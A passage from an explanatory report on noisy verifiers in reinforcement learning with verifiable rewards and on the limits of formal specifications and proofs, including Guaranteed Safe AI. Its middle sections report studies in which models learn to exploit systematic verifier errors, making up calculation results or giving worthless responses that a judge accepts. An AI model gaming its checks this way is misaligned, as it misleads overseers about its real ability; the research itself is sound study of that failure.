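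Ruhlmann and colleagues avoid RoPE's assumption by correcting the answer as well as the observation. Their method also uses the labelled cases to learn how to turn a real observation into matching simulated observations, from which the simulation-trained network produces a first posterior. A second network then learns to move samples from that posterior towards the known answers, without anyone having to identify which part of the model was wrong. On artificial benchmarks and real data sets, the method gave more accurate estimates and better uncertainties than standard simulation-based methods. In particle physics, researchers can often use control data from processes they already understand. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that, in a realistic example from that field, optimal transport corrected the simulator well enough for the quantities of interest.

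These methods depend on where the labels come from. Ruhlmann and colleagues allow the labelled cases to come from a more detailed simulator instead of an experiment, but then that simulator's errors carry over to the repaired network. O'Callaghan and colleagues did without labelled sets because, they say, these are often unavailable.

Researchers also learn little from labels about conditions the labels don't cover. Suppose the instrument multiplies *z* by 1.2 when *z* is between 40 and 60, but by 1.4 when *z* is 100 or more, and the largest reference object has *z* = 60. An object with *z* = 100 gives a reading of 140, from which the corrected model infers a *z* of about 117. The reading doesn't look strange, and the model still gives the right answers for all the reference objects. Researchers looking for small proteins would have a similar problem if they calibrated with large ones.

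## What happens when a model is trained against a checker that makes mistakes?

If a checker's mistakes are random, a model usually still learns from it, though more slowly. But if the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can reproduce, training may stall or even make the model lose the skill it was meant to learn. This can happen even when the checker looked accurate before training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards weights each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average, and makes answers with positive weights more likely. The verifier is the only source of information about which answers are correct, so a wrong answer that it accepts gets the same weight as a right answer that it accepts.

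### The verifier as a noisy instrument

The factory sensor from the earlier sections is a useful comparison. For a verifier, the hidden state is whether the answer is right, and the observation is the reward. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Right answers therefore earn 1 − FNR on average and wrong answers earn FPR. The difference is

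J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If a share *a* of the model's answers are right, the expected reward is

E[*r*] = (1 − FNR) × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*) = FPR + J × *a*

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. The table compares three verifiers, assuming a large group of answers to each question:

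| | Perfect verifier | FPR 0.2, FNR 0.3 | FPR 0.6, FNR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average reward overall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Average weight of a right answer | +1.22 | +0.61 | −0.12 |
| Average weight of a wrong answer | −0.82 | −0.41 | +0.08 |

Training with the second verifier still favours right answers, but half as strongly, while training with the third favours wrong answers. The third verifier gives the highest average reward, so a high average reward doesn't show that a verifier is good.

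### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

The gap between the average weights of right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to work out what happens over many updates. They simplify the model to a choice between a right and a wrong answer, where *p* is the probability of the wrong one. Each update shifts the log-odds of the wrong answer by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) × J/σ. Converting that shift into a change in *p* brings in another factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

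d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. If J is positive, *p* falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, though a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the time this takes compared with a perfect verifier. The equation also implies that a model that never gets a question right learns nothing from it, even with a perfect verifier, because the right-hand side is zero when *p* = 1.

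To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs, it solved these shares:

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
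|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The effect of training changes direction at J = 0. Training against a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss wiped out almost all of the model's ability.

At the same J of 0.3, false positives also hurt training more than false negatives. The equation can explain this because σ depends on the type of error. About 87% of answers were wrong at the start, so a verifier that made only false negatives would accept about 4% of all answers (σ = 0.19), while one that made only false positives would accept about 74% (σ = 0.44). J/σ would therefore be less than half as large with only false positives, though the difference is smaller in practice when each question has just eight answers, as here. Rad and colleagues instead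 link the result to their formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of the result. The models in this experiment were still wrong more than 79% of the time, so the early-training explanation fits better.

The experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that open. Other evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training then settles where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty, and a smaller J weakens that pull. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that random errors lower the final accuracy in this setting. On school mathematics problems, their small Qwen model reached 74.3% with perfect rewards, 65.9% with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3,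 and 48.4% with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power could make up the difference, using two small models trained on school mathematics with different numbers of answers per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. The effect of checker errors also depends on the model being trained. In their synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

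### Error rates of real checkers

Real verifiers mostly have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. An AI judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. El Mansouri and colleagues found that a model that scores code rejected 23.3% of correct code and accepted 53% of incorrect code, for a J of about 0.24.

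Rule-based answer checkers usually err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key, depending on their settings. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers its fault. But when a language model wrote additional tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected a correct program. Even a proof checker that never errs about the theorem it receives can accept a proof of the wrong statement (see the next section).

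If these rates stayed fixed, J would imply that training against any of these checkers should work. But the FPR is an average over the wrong answers a model gives, and training changes those answers, so the FPR can change even if the verifier stays the same. Faulty parts in a factory don't change in response to the sensor, so a measured error rate stays useful there for much longer.

### Errors that training can reinforce

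*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. With random errors, the checker rejects every right answer with the same probability, or accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the question or the answer, such as its format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model produces the feature that causes it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

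In the earlier group of eight answers, the verifier accepted two, and each received a weight of +1.7. Suppose one of those two is wrong and the verifier accepted it for its style. The update makes both the right answer and the style more likely. If the style is easier to reproduce than correct reasoning, it becomes common faster, which raises the FPR. A random false positive doesn't have this effect, because the next answer in the same style is no more likely to be accepted than any other wrong answer.

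Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a perfect verifier is easy to build. They added one type of error at a time and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates. The table shows how often each model then answered new questions correctly:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
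| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a keyword linked to sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a keyword linked to bad working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

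Systematic false negatives did little harm when the model could avoid them. The models stopped using the rejected format and then learned normally. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic still improved, although it took longer. This works only if the verifier accepts some correct answers, so a model can't learn a subject from a verifier that rejects every answer in it.

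Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 updates. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so each answer's weight in the update was close to zero and learning stopped. Sim2Reason's 5% tolerance for physics answers carries a similar risk, though its models did improve on real exam questions.

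The two keywords had very different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model reasoned much as before when it added the first keyword. With the second, it started making up the result of a calculation, and training rewarded it for answering this way regardless of the result.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a conditional advantage, which is the average weight that a perfect verifier would have given to answers containing a certain phrase. It is positive if those answers are better than average. They made 51 different phrases trigger false acceptance, with a separate training run for each. Phrases that were common at first and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rare ones with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Four of the runs show the pattern:

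| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

In the first run, the verifier would initially have accepted at most about 16% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, so its J was at least about 0.84. Training collapsed with this verifier but was barely slowed by one that made random errors and had a J of 0.5. An audit that reported only J would have ranked the worse verifier higher.

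A verifier that makes fewer errors can still train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer, either above or below. It made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because it pushed their estimates in one direction. Making an exploitable error less reliable did help. When the harmful keyword worked only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it and trained almost normally. A wrong answer with the keyword then earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for a right answer.

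The researchers planted these errors in an arithmetic task, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with verifiers that people actually use. In one study, training against an AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics, mostly because the model learned to give worthless responses that the judge accepted. But models don't exploit every flaw. In another study, programming tests inflated rewards by accepting some wrong programs, yet the share of false positives did not grow over 800 updates.

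### Better models make mistakes that are harder to spot

A verifier's error rates can also change without any training against it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B (an FPR of 0.32) and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. J can't exceed 1 − FPR, so Qwen2.5-72B's J was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

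Zhou and colleagues explain that weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious slips. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o, a better verifier, improved accuracy only slightly more than filtering them with a 7-billion-parameter model.

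This comparison is between two different models, not one model before and after training, and neither had learned from the verifier's rewards. It suggests that an FPR measured on a model's early answers will be too low later in training, even if the model never learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key, because almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers.

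### Correcting the reward

If someone knows a verifier's error rates, they can correct its rewards on average. The formula that El Mansouri and colleagues use is

corrected reward = (*r* − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for right answers and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for wrong ones, the same as with a perfect verifier.

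This correction only shifts and rescales every reward, so the usual training rule cancels it by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. For the small Qwen model, correction raised accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, recovering a little over half of the accuracy lost to noise. A small Llama model reached 68.5% with correction, compared with 53.0% without it and 65.7% with perfect rewards.

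It is odd for corrected noisy rewards to beat perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise. But under the rule without the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every weight by 1/J, which is 2 here. That strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, much as a higher learning rate would. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger updates. In any case, the correction cannot identify which rewards were wrong.

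When a verifier's error rates were unknown, the researchers set aside 20% of the problems, whose right answers they knew, and changed numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. They counted the verifier's mistakes on these answers and used the counts to correct the rewards on the other problems. Accuracy improved by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But an answer with an altered number may be easier to reject than a mistake the model would make itself, so the estimated false positive rate could be too low.

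Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a case where correction failed even when it used the true error rates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys, which earlier researchers had taken from that model's own mistakes. Earlier work had found that such keys did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were unsuitable, mainly because they were actually right. They removed these, leaving 12,769 problems. When half of the keys were wrong, neither a correction developed by Cai and colleagues nor four other modified training rules did better than ordinary training. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data.

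A verifier's average J can be positive even if its rewards make the model worse on some questions. Suppose the verifier is perfect on half the questions, so J is 1. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on the other half, so the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the 40% of wrong answers that match the key. On those questions J = 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. J averages 0.3 over all the questions, which would suggest a noisy but useful verifier. Dividing every reward by 0.3 would strengthen the learning on the good questions and the damage on the bad ones equally.

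Mistakes in real data had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular data set for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' method did not consistently help.

### What the training reward can reveal

When nobody knows the right answers, the average reward may be the only measure of progress, but it doesn't identify the model's accuracy. With the verifier whose FPR is 0.2 and FNR is 0.3, a model that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.40. If the average reward rises to 0.60, the model may now be right 80% of the time, or it may still be right 40% of the time while the FPR has risen to 0.53.

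A very high reward can still be informative. With an FNR of 0.3, even a model that was always right would earn only 0.7 on average, so an average reward of 0.9 means the error rates have changed. The cause may be harmless, for example if the model has learned to avoid a format that the verifier rejects. But the change is a reason to look at the answers, and detecting it this way requires no new labels.

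A clearer warning is a training reward that rises without a matching rise in accuracy on separate problems with known answers. When every key was wrong, Zhu and Kang's model received an average training reward 149% higher than with clean keys, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give. Its accuracy on separate tests was 8.5 to 10 points lower. Such a gap means the reward has become misleading, but the model may not have lost any skill. The flawed programming tests mentioned above raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20.

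Accuracy on a public test can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards, with a J of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. This makes the literature harder to interpret, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model.

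The best protection is to use a perfect verifier for at least some training updates. When Egashira and colleagues did this for one update in ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier on every second update. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that the flawed verifier had wrongly accepted and combined it with correct reasoning.

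For tasks without known answers, a perfect verifier is available only for cases people can already check, which tend to be easier. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that verifiers rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% to the hardest quarter. Error rates measured on checkable cases may therefore be a poor guide to error rates on the cases for which people need the model.

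## What does a formal specification guarantee if it may not say what was meant?

When a proof checker accepts a proof that a program meets a specification, the program meets it on every input the specification covers. The checker receives only the formal text, so it can't check whether that text matches what people wanted. In one benchmark that people wrote carefully, about half of the specifications were wrong.

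### What a proof checker establishes

A test runs a program on chosen inputs, while a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the chain may be very hard, but checking it is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If the model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Getting an invalid proof past the checker is almost impossible because it is a small program that people have verified.

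A proof checker almost never accepts a proof that fails to establish the formal statement. The remaining risks are that the statement is wrong or that the program in the proof differs from the program that runs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's software into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and produced 16 sets of fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the software is correct, because such a proof covers only the translation and the properties somebody chose to state.

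Even a program written in Lean depends on code outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow (a write past the end of allotted memory) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on. A 2026 post of the same name on jmason.ie quotes results in which the application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered.

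### Sorting a list by throwing it away

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a simple example of a bad specification. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order:

for all positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, and the checker correctly accepts it.

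Suppose we add that the output must contain the same values as the input. The empty list now fails, but a program can still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], dropping one of the 3s. To rule that out, the specification has to require each value to occur equally often in both lists, which leaves [1, 3, 3] as the only permitted output.

A specification can also require too much. If the writer of a sorting specification types < instead of ≤, no program can meet it, because the two 3s in an input like [3, 1, 3] can't be put in strictly increasing order.

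By the definitions given earlier, the increasing-order specification is unsound, because it allows unintended behaviour, and the one with < is incomplete, because it rules out intended behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words this way, but *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses them the other way round. It calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones, so the increasing-order specification, which allows an empty list, is sound but incomplete.

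Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every returned element to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because nothing in it requires the common elements to be returned.

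Specifications usually also have a precondition, which states the inputs that the program must handle. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing list, it excludes sorted lists with repeats, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program could then have a valid proof and still do anything when given such a list. A proof "for all inputs" covers only the inputs that meet the precondition, so if no input meets it, every program passes.

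### How often specifications are wrong

The most thorough audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 read each description, wrote their own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the human one. When they could not prove equivalence, they had to argue which specification was at fault and give a counterexample where possible.

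The audit found 80 of the 161 human-written specifications arguably wrong. The researchers inspected Claude's reasoning and sent every finding to the benchmark's authors, who accepted them all. GPT-5.4 and Kimi separately found the benchmark at fault in most of the same cases, though their verdicts did not count towards the total.

In 48 of the 80, the writer made a mistake expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where "if … then" was needed. Suppose the intended rule is that for every number *i*, if *i* is a position in the list, the item there is positive. With "and" instead, the rule requires every number to be a position in the list, which is impossible, so no program can meet it. Another 12 problems had precedence errors, in which Lean groups the parts of a formula differently from how the writer intended. The most common of the remaining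 errors was misreading the English description.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification. Claude did so for 34 problems, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Some of those programs may have been right anyway, since a specification that is too weak also admits correct programs. But a developer who trained a model on such specifications, as Ma and colleagues did with theirs, would give the same reward to a wrong program that met the specification. These rewards would be systematic false positives, the kind most harmful to training.

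Other benchmarks have similar problems, though CLEVER may be unusually bad. Amster and colleagues report that the makers of another benchmark reviewed their own specifications and judged about one in ten to be too weak and another one in six to represent the task poorly.

Specifications written by AI also vary in quality. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked for a specification of each. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, while other leading models got 51.1–57.8% and open models got 21.5–25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise reports that when models translate English into formal rules for AI agents, the results are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning.

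In the CLEVER audit, by contrast, the agents produced valid specifications for 87.0–98.8% of problems. The two studies used different problems and different standards of validity. The audit counted a specification as valid if the agent comparing it with the human one found it an admissible reading of the English, although the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues ran each specification on test cases, including ones that competitors had designed to break other people's programs.

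Using a tool to write a specification for an existing program risks treating the program's bugs as correct behaviour. Amster and colleagues mention two tools, SpecGen and AutoSpec, that keep whichever candidate specification the verifier accepts. If the program has a bug, this procedure favours specifications that permit it. For example, a sorting program that wrongly drops repeated values would be proved to meet the specification "the output is strictly increasing and contains the same values as the input".

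A specification written from a description of a program's purpose can reveal a fault when the program violates it. Lahiri reports that postconditions (statements of what must hold of the output) written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark drawn from large Java projects. These postconditions were useful, since some of the bugs they caught had escaped an older tool, but the other seven in eight bugs were compatible with them.

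If a model writes both the specification and the program, rewarding it whenever the proof succeeds encourages weaker specifications. AlphaVerus, another system that Amster and colleagues describe, tries to prevent this by searching for a trivial program that meets the specification. This search would catch the sorting specification that a program can meet by returning an empty list, but it might miss a specification if every wrong program that meets it is complicated.

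### Ways to check a specification

Test cases are the most direct check. Agarwal and colleagues convert each specification into a program that can accept or reject a concrete case. A correct specification accepts valid inputs and right outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. This catches specifications that are too strict or too loose, but only if a test case exposes the error. As the researchers added more tests and made them more varied, the measured success rate kept falling. For CLEVER, automatic tests in an earlier study flagged 18 specifications as defective, far fewer than the 80 in the later audit.

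Tests also need known answers. For some tasks that nobody can check at full size, people can still supply answers for small cases, because they understand what would count as a solution much better than they can produce one. For example, anyone can say how a list of three numbers should look after sorting. If the specification gets enough small cases right, a proof can extend the guarantee to lists of a billion. This doesn't work when people disagree or don't know what a good answer would look like even in small cases.

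Another check translates the specification back into English. In claimcheck, one model describes the formal text without being given the original requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. Reading "sort a list" beforehand would bias the first model toward describing the formal text as a specification for sorting. The system missed more errors when the researchers gave the first model the requirement.

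They tested it on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Many of the correct statements had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so a judge could not score well just by spotting edits. The table shows the average of two percentages, the share of correct statements accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
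| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Translation back into English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

In Lean, back-translation scored better overall than the single model with the list because it accepted about 87% of correct statements instead of about 70%. But it rejected only 88.4% of wrong statements, while the single model rejected 95.9%. If half of all specifications are wrong, as in CLEVER, about 12% of those that pass back-translation would be wrong, compared with about 5% of those that pass the single model. Someone who plans to rely on the proofs may therefore prefer the single model, even though it rejects more correct statements.

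Real errors may also be harder to catch, since the researchers made most of the wrong statements by a simple rule, such as negating the original. The benefit also depends on which model is the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, another model they tried, did about as well in a single call with the list as with a back-translation beside the formal text. An earlier comparison they cite found back-translation considerably worse than showing one model both texts.

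Another option is to formalise the same requirement twice and try to prove the two versions equivalent. This works if the two writers make different mistakes. In the few cases where the CLEVER audit found a proof of equivalence with a faulty specification, both versions had the same error, shared a faulty definition, or were impossible for any program to meet. CLEVER's rule counts two impossible specifications as equivalent, however different they look. The audit also found 13 sound specifications in the benchmark that never matched any the agents wrote, because the English allowed more than one reasonable reading. Most of the differences were in how to handle unusual inputs, which the description didn't settle.

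Writing the second version in another formal language would guard against errors specific to one language, such as precedence mistakes, but it makes the versions harder to compare. The competition problems that Amster and colleagues used have independent versions in several languages, and in 63% of the problems shared by Lean and Isabelle, even the number of numerals differs. Somebody still has to establish that the two statements mean the same thing, and every version can repeat the same misreading of the English.

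Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Asked to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4], and no proof can settle which was meant. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and has the user pick the correct output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. If all the candidates share the same misunderstanding, though, they won't disagree on any input that would reveal it.

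### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Some useful specifications avoid most of these difficulties because they require very little. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

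The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test became a statement about every input instead of a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The core of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work led to fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

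This is a major achievement because attackers exploit buffer overflows, and the proofs rule them out for the programs and conditions covered, even on inputs that nobody has tried. Nobody had to decide what each library is for, since hardly any user wants a crash.

The specification makes the guarantee's limits explicit. It covers 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. It applies to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V, and it assumes that Linux behaves as modelled. Because the proof is about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler, but the proof does not cover the same library compiled for another processor, which is a different program. Most deployed computers use other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports an end-to-end proof about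 a Linux program for x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

A library can also meet the specification and still give wrong answers. If libexpat silently dropped every second line of a file, it would not crash, and the proof would still hold unless the fault happened to violate one of the assertions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They are harder to detect than crashes because they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Someone would have to write the implicit rules down before a proof could rule these errors out.

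### Why a famous theorem is an easier case

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

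A reader who trusts the checker can learn what Claude proved by reading only the final statement and the definitions it uses, rather than all 13 million lines. Here, those definitions are little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. An error in an intermediate theorem does no harm as long as the final statement is right and the checker accepts the whole proof.

Mathematicians have also discussed this statement for centuries, so they would notice most mistakes in it. Some mistakes would even make a proof impossible. If the writer forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Forgetting a requirement in a sorting specification instead makes the proof easier. A mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove, for example if the formal version covered only even values of *n*, but a reader would probably notice this in a one-line statement.

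A program usually has no agreed statement to compare its formal specification with. The requirements may fill hundreds of pages and depend on definitions written for that program alone, and they change. The biggest difficulty is that many of them concern what happens outside the computer, and it is unclear whether people can specify the world well enough to prove anything about it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

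Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, so it is a forward model in this report's sense. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

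For example, suppose an AI system decides once a minute whether to switch on a tank's heater, and the safety specification is that the tank's temperature never exceeds 100 degrees. According to the world model, the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute, and the tank never warms up while the heater is off. Engineers add an override that keeps the heater off whenever the temperature is above 98. If the temperature is 98 or less, it can't rise above 100 in the next minute, and if it is above 98, it can't rise at all. So a tank that starts at or below 100 degrees never exceeds 100. The proof holds whatever the AI system decides, so nobody needs to understand the neural network inside it.

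Now suppose the real heater adds 3 degrees a minute. From 98 degrees, the tank reaches 101. The proof is still valid for the tank as specified, but it doesn't apply to the real one.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for bridges and buildings, and observes that the plan would go far beyond them. Because a model of steel and wind is only approximate, engineers measure materials, add a safety margin and inspect the result, and they don't usually claim to have proved that a bridge is safe.

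Proponents can answer that a world model need not be exact. If it allows the heater to add anything up to 4 degrees a minute, and the override acts above 96 degrees, the proof also covers the real heater, though the tank runs slightly cooler. But as with simulators, a wide range does not help with causes that the model leaves out, such as a chemical reaction that warms the tank while the heater is off.

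People are much harder to model than tanks. Proving that an AI assistant's advice will not lead to harm would require a world model that covers how people react to the advice, including people who try to misuse it. No accepted equations describe these reactions. The safety specification would also need a formal definition of harm, which is a far harder version of the sorting problem. A cautious model could allow for anything a person might do after reading a message. But people might do terrible things after reading almost any message, so the verifier would have to reject almost every message, and the assistant would be safe but useless. I think the dispute depends on whether a world model can be cautious enough to be true and still narrow enough for the system to be useful.

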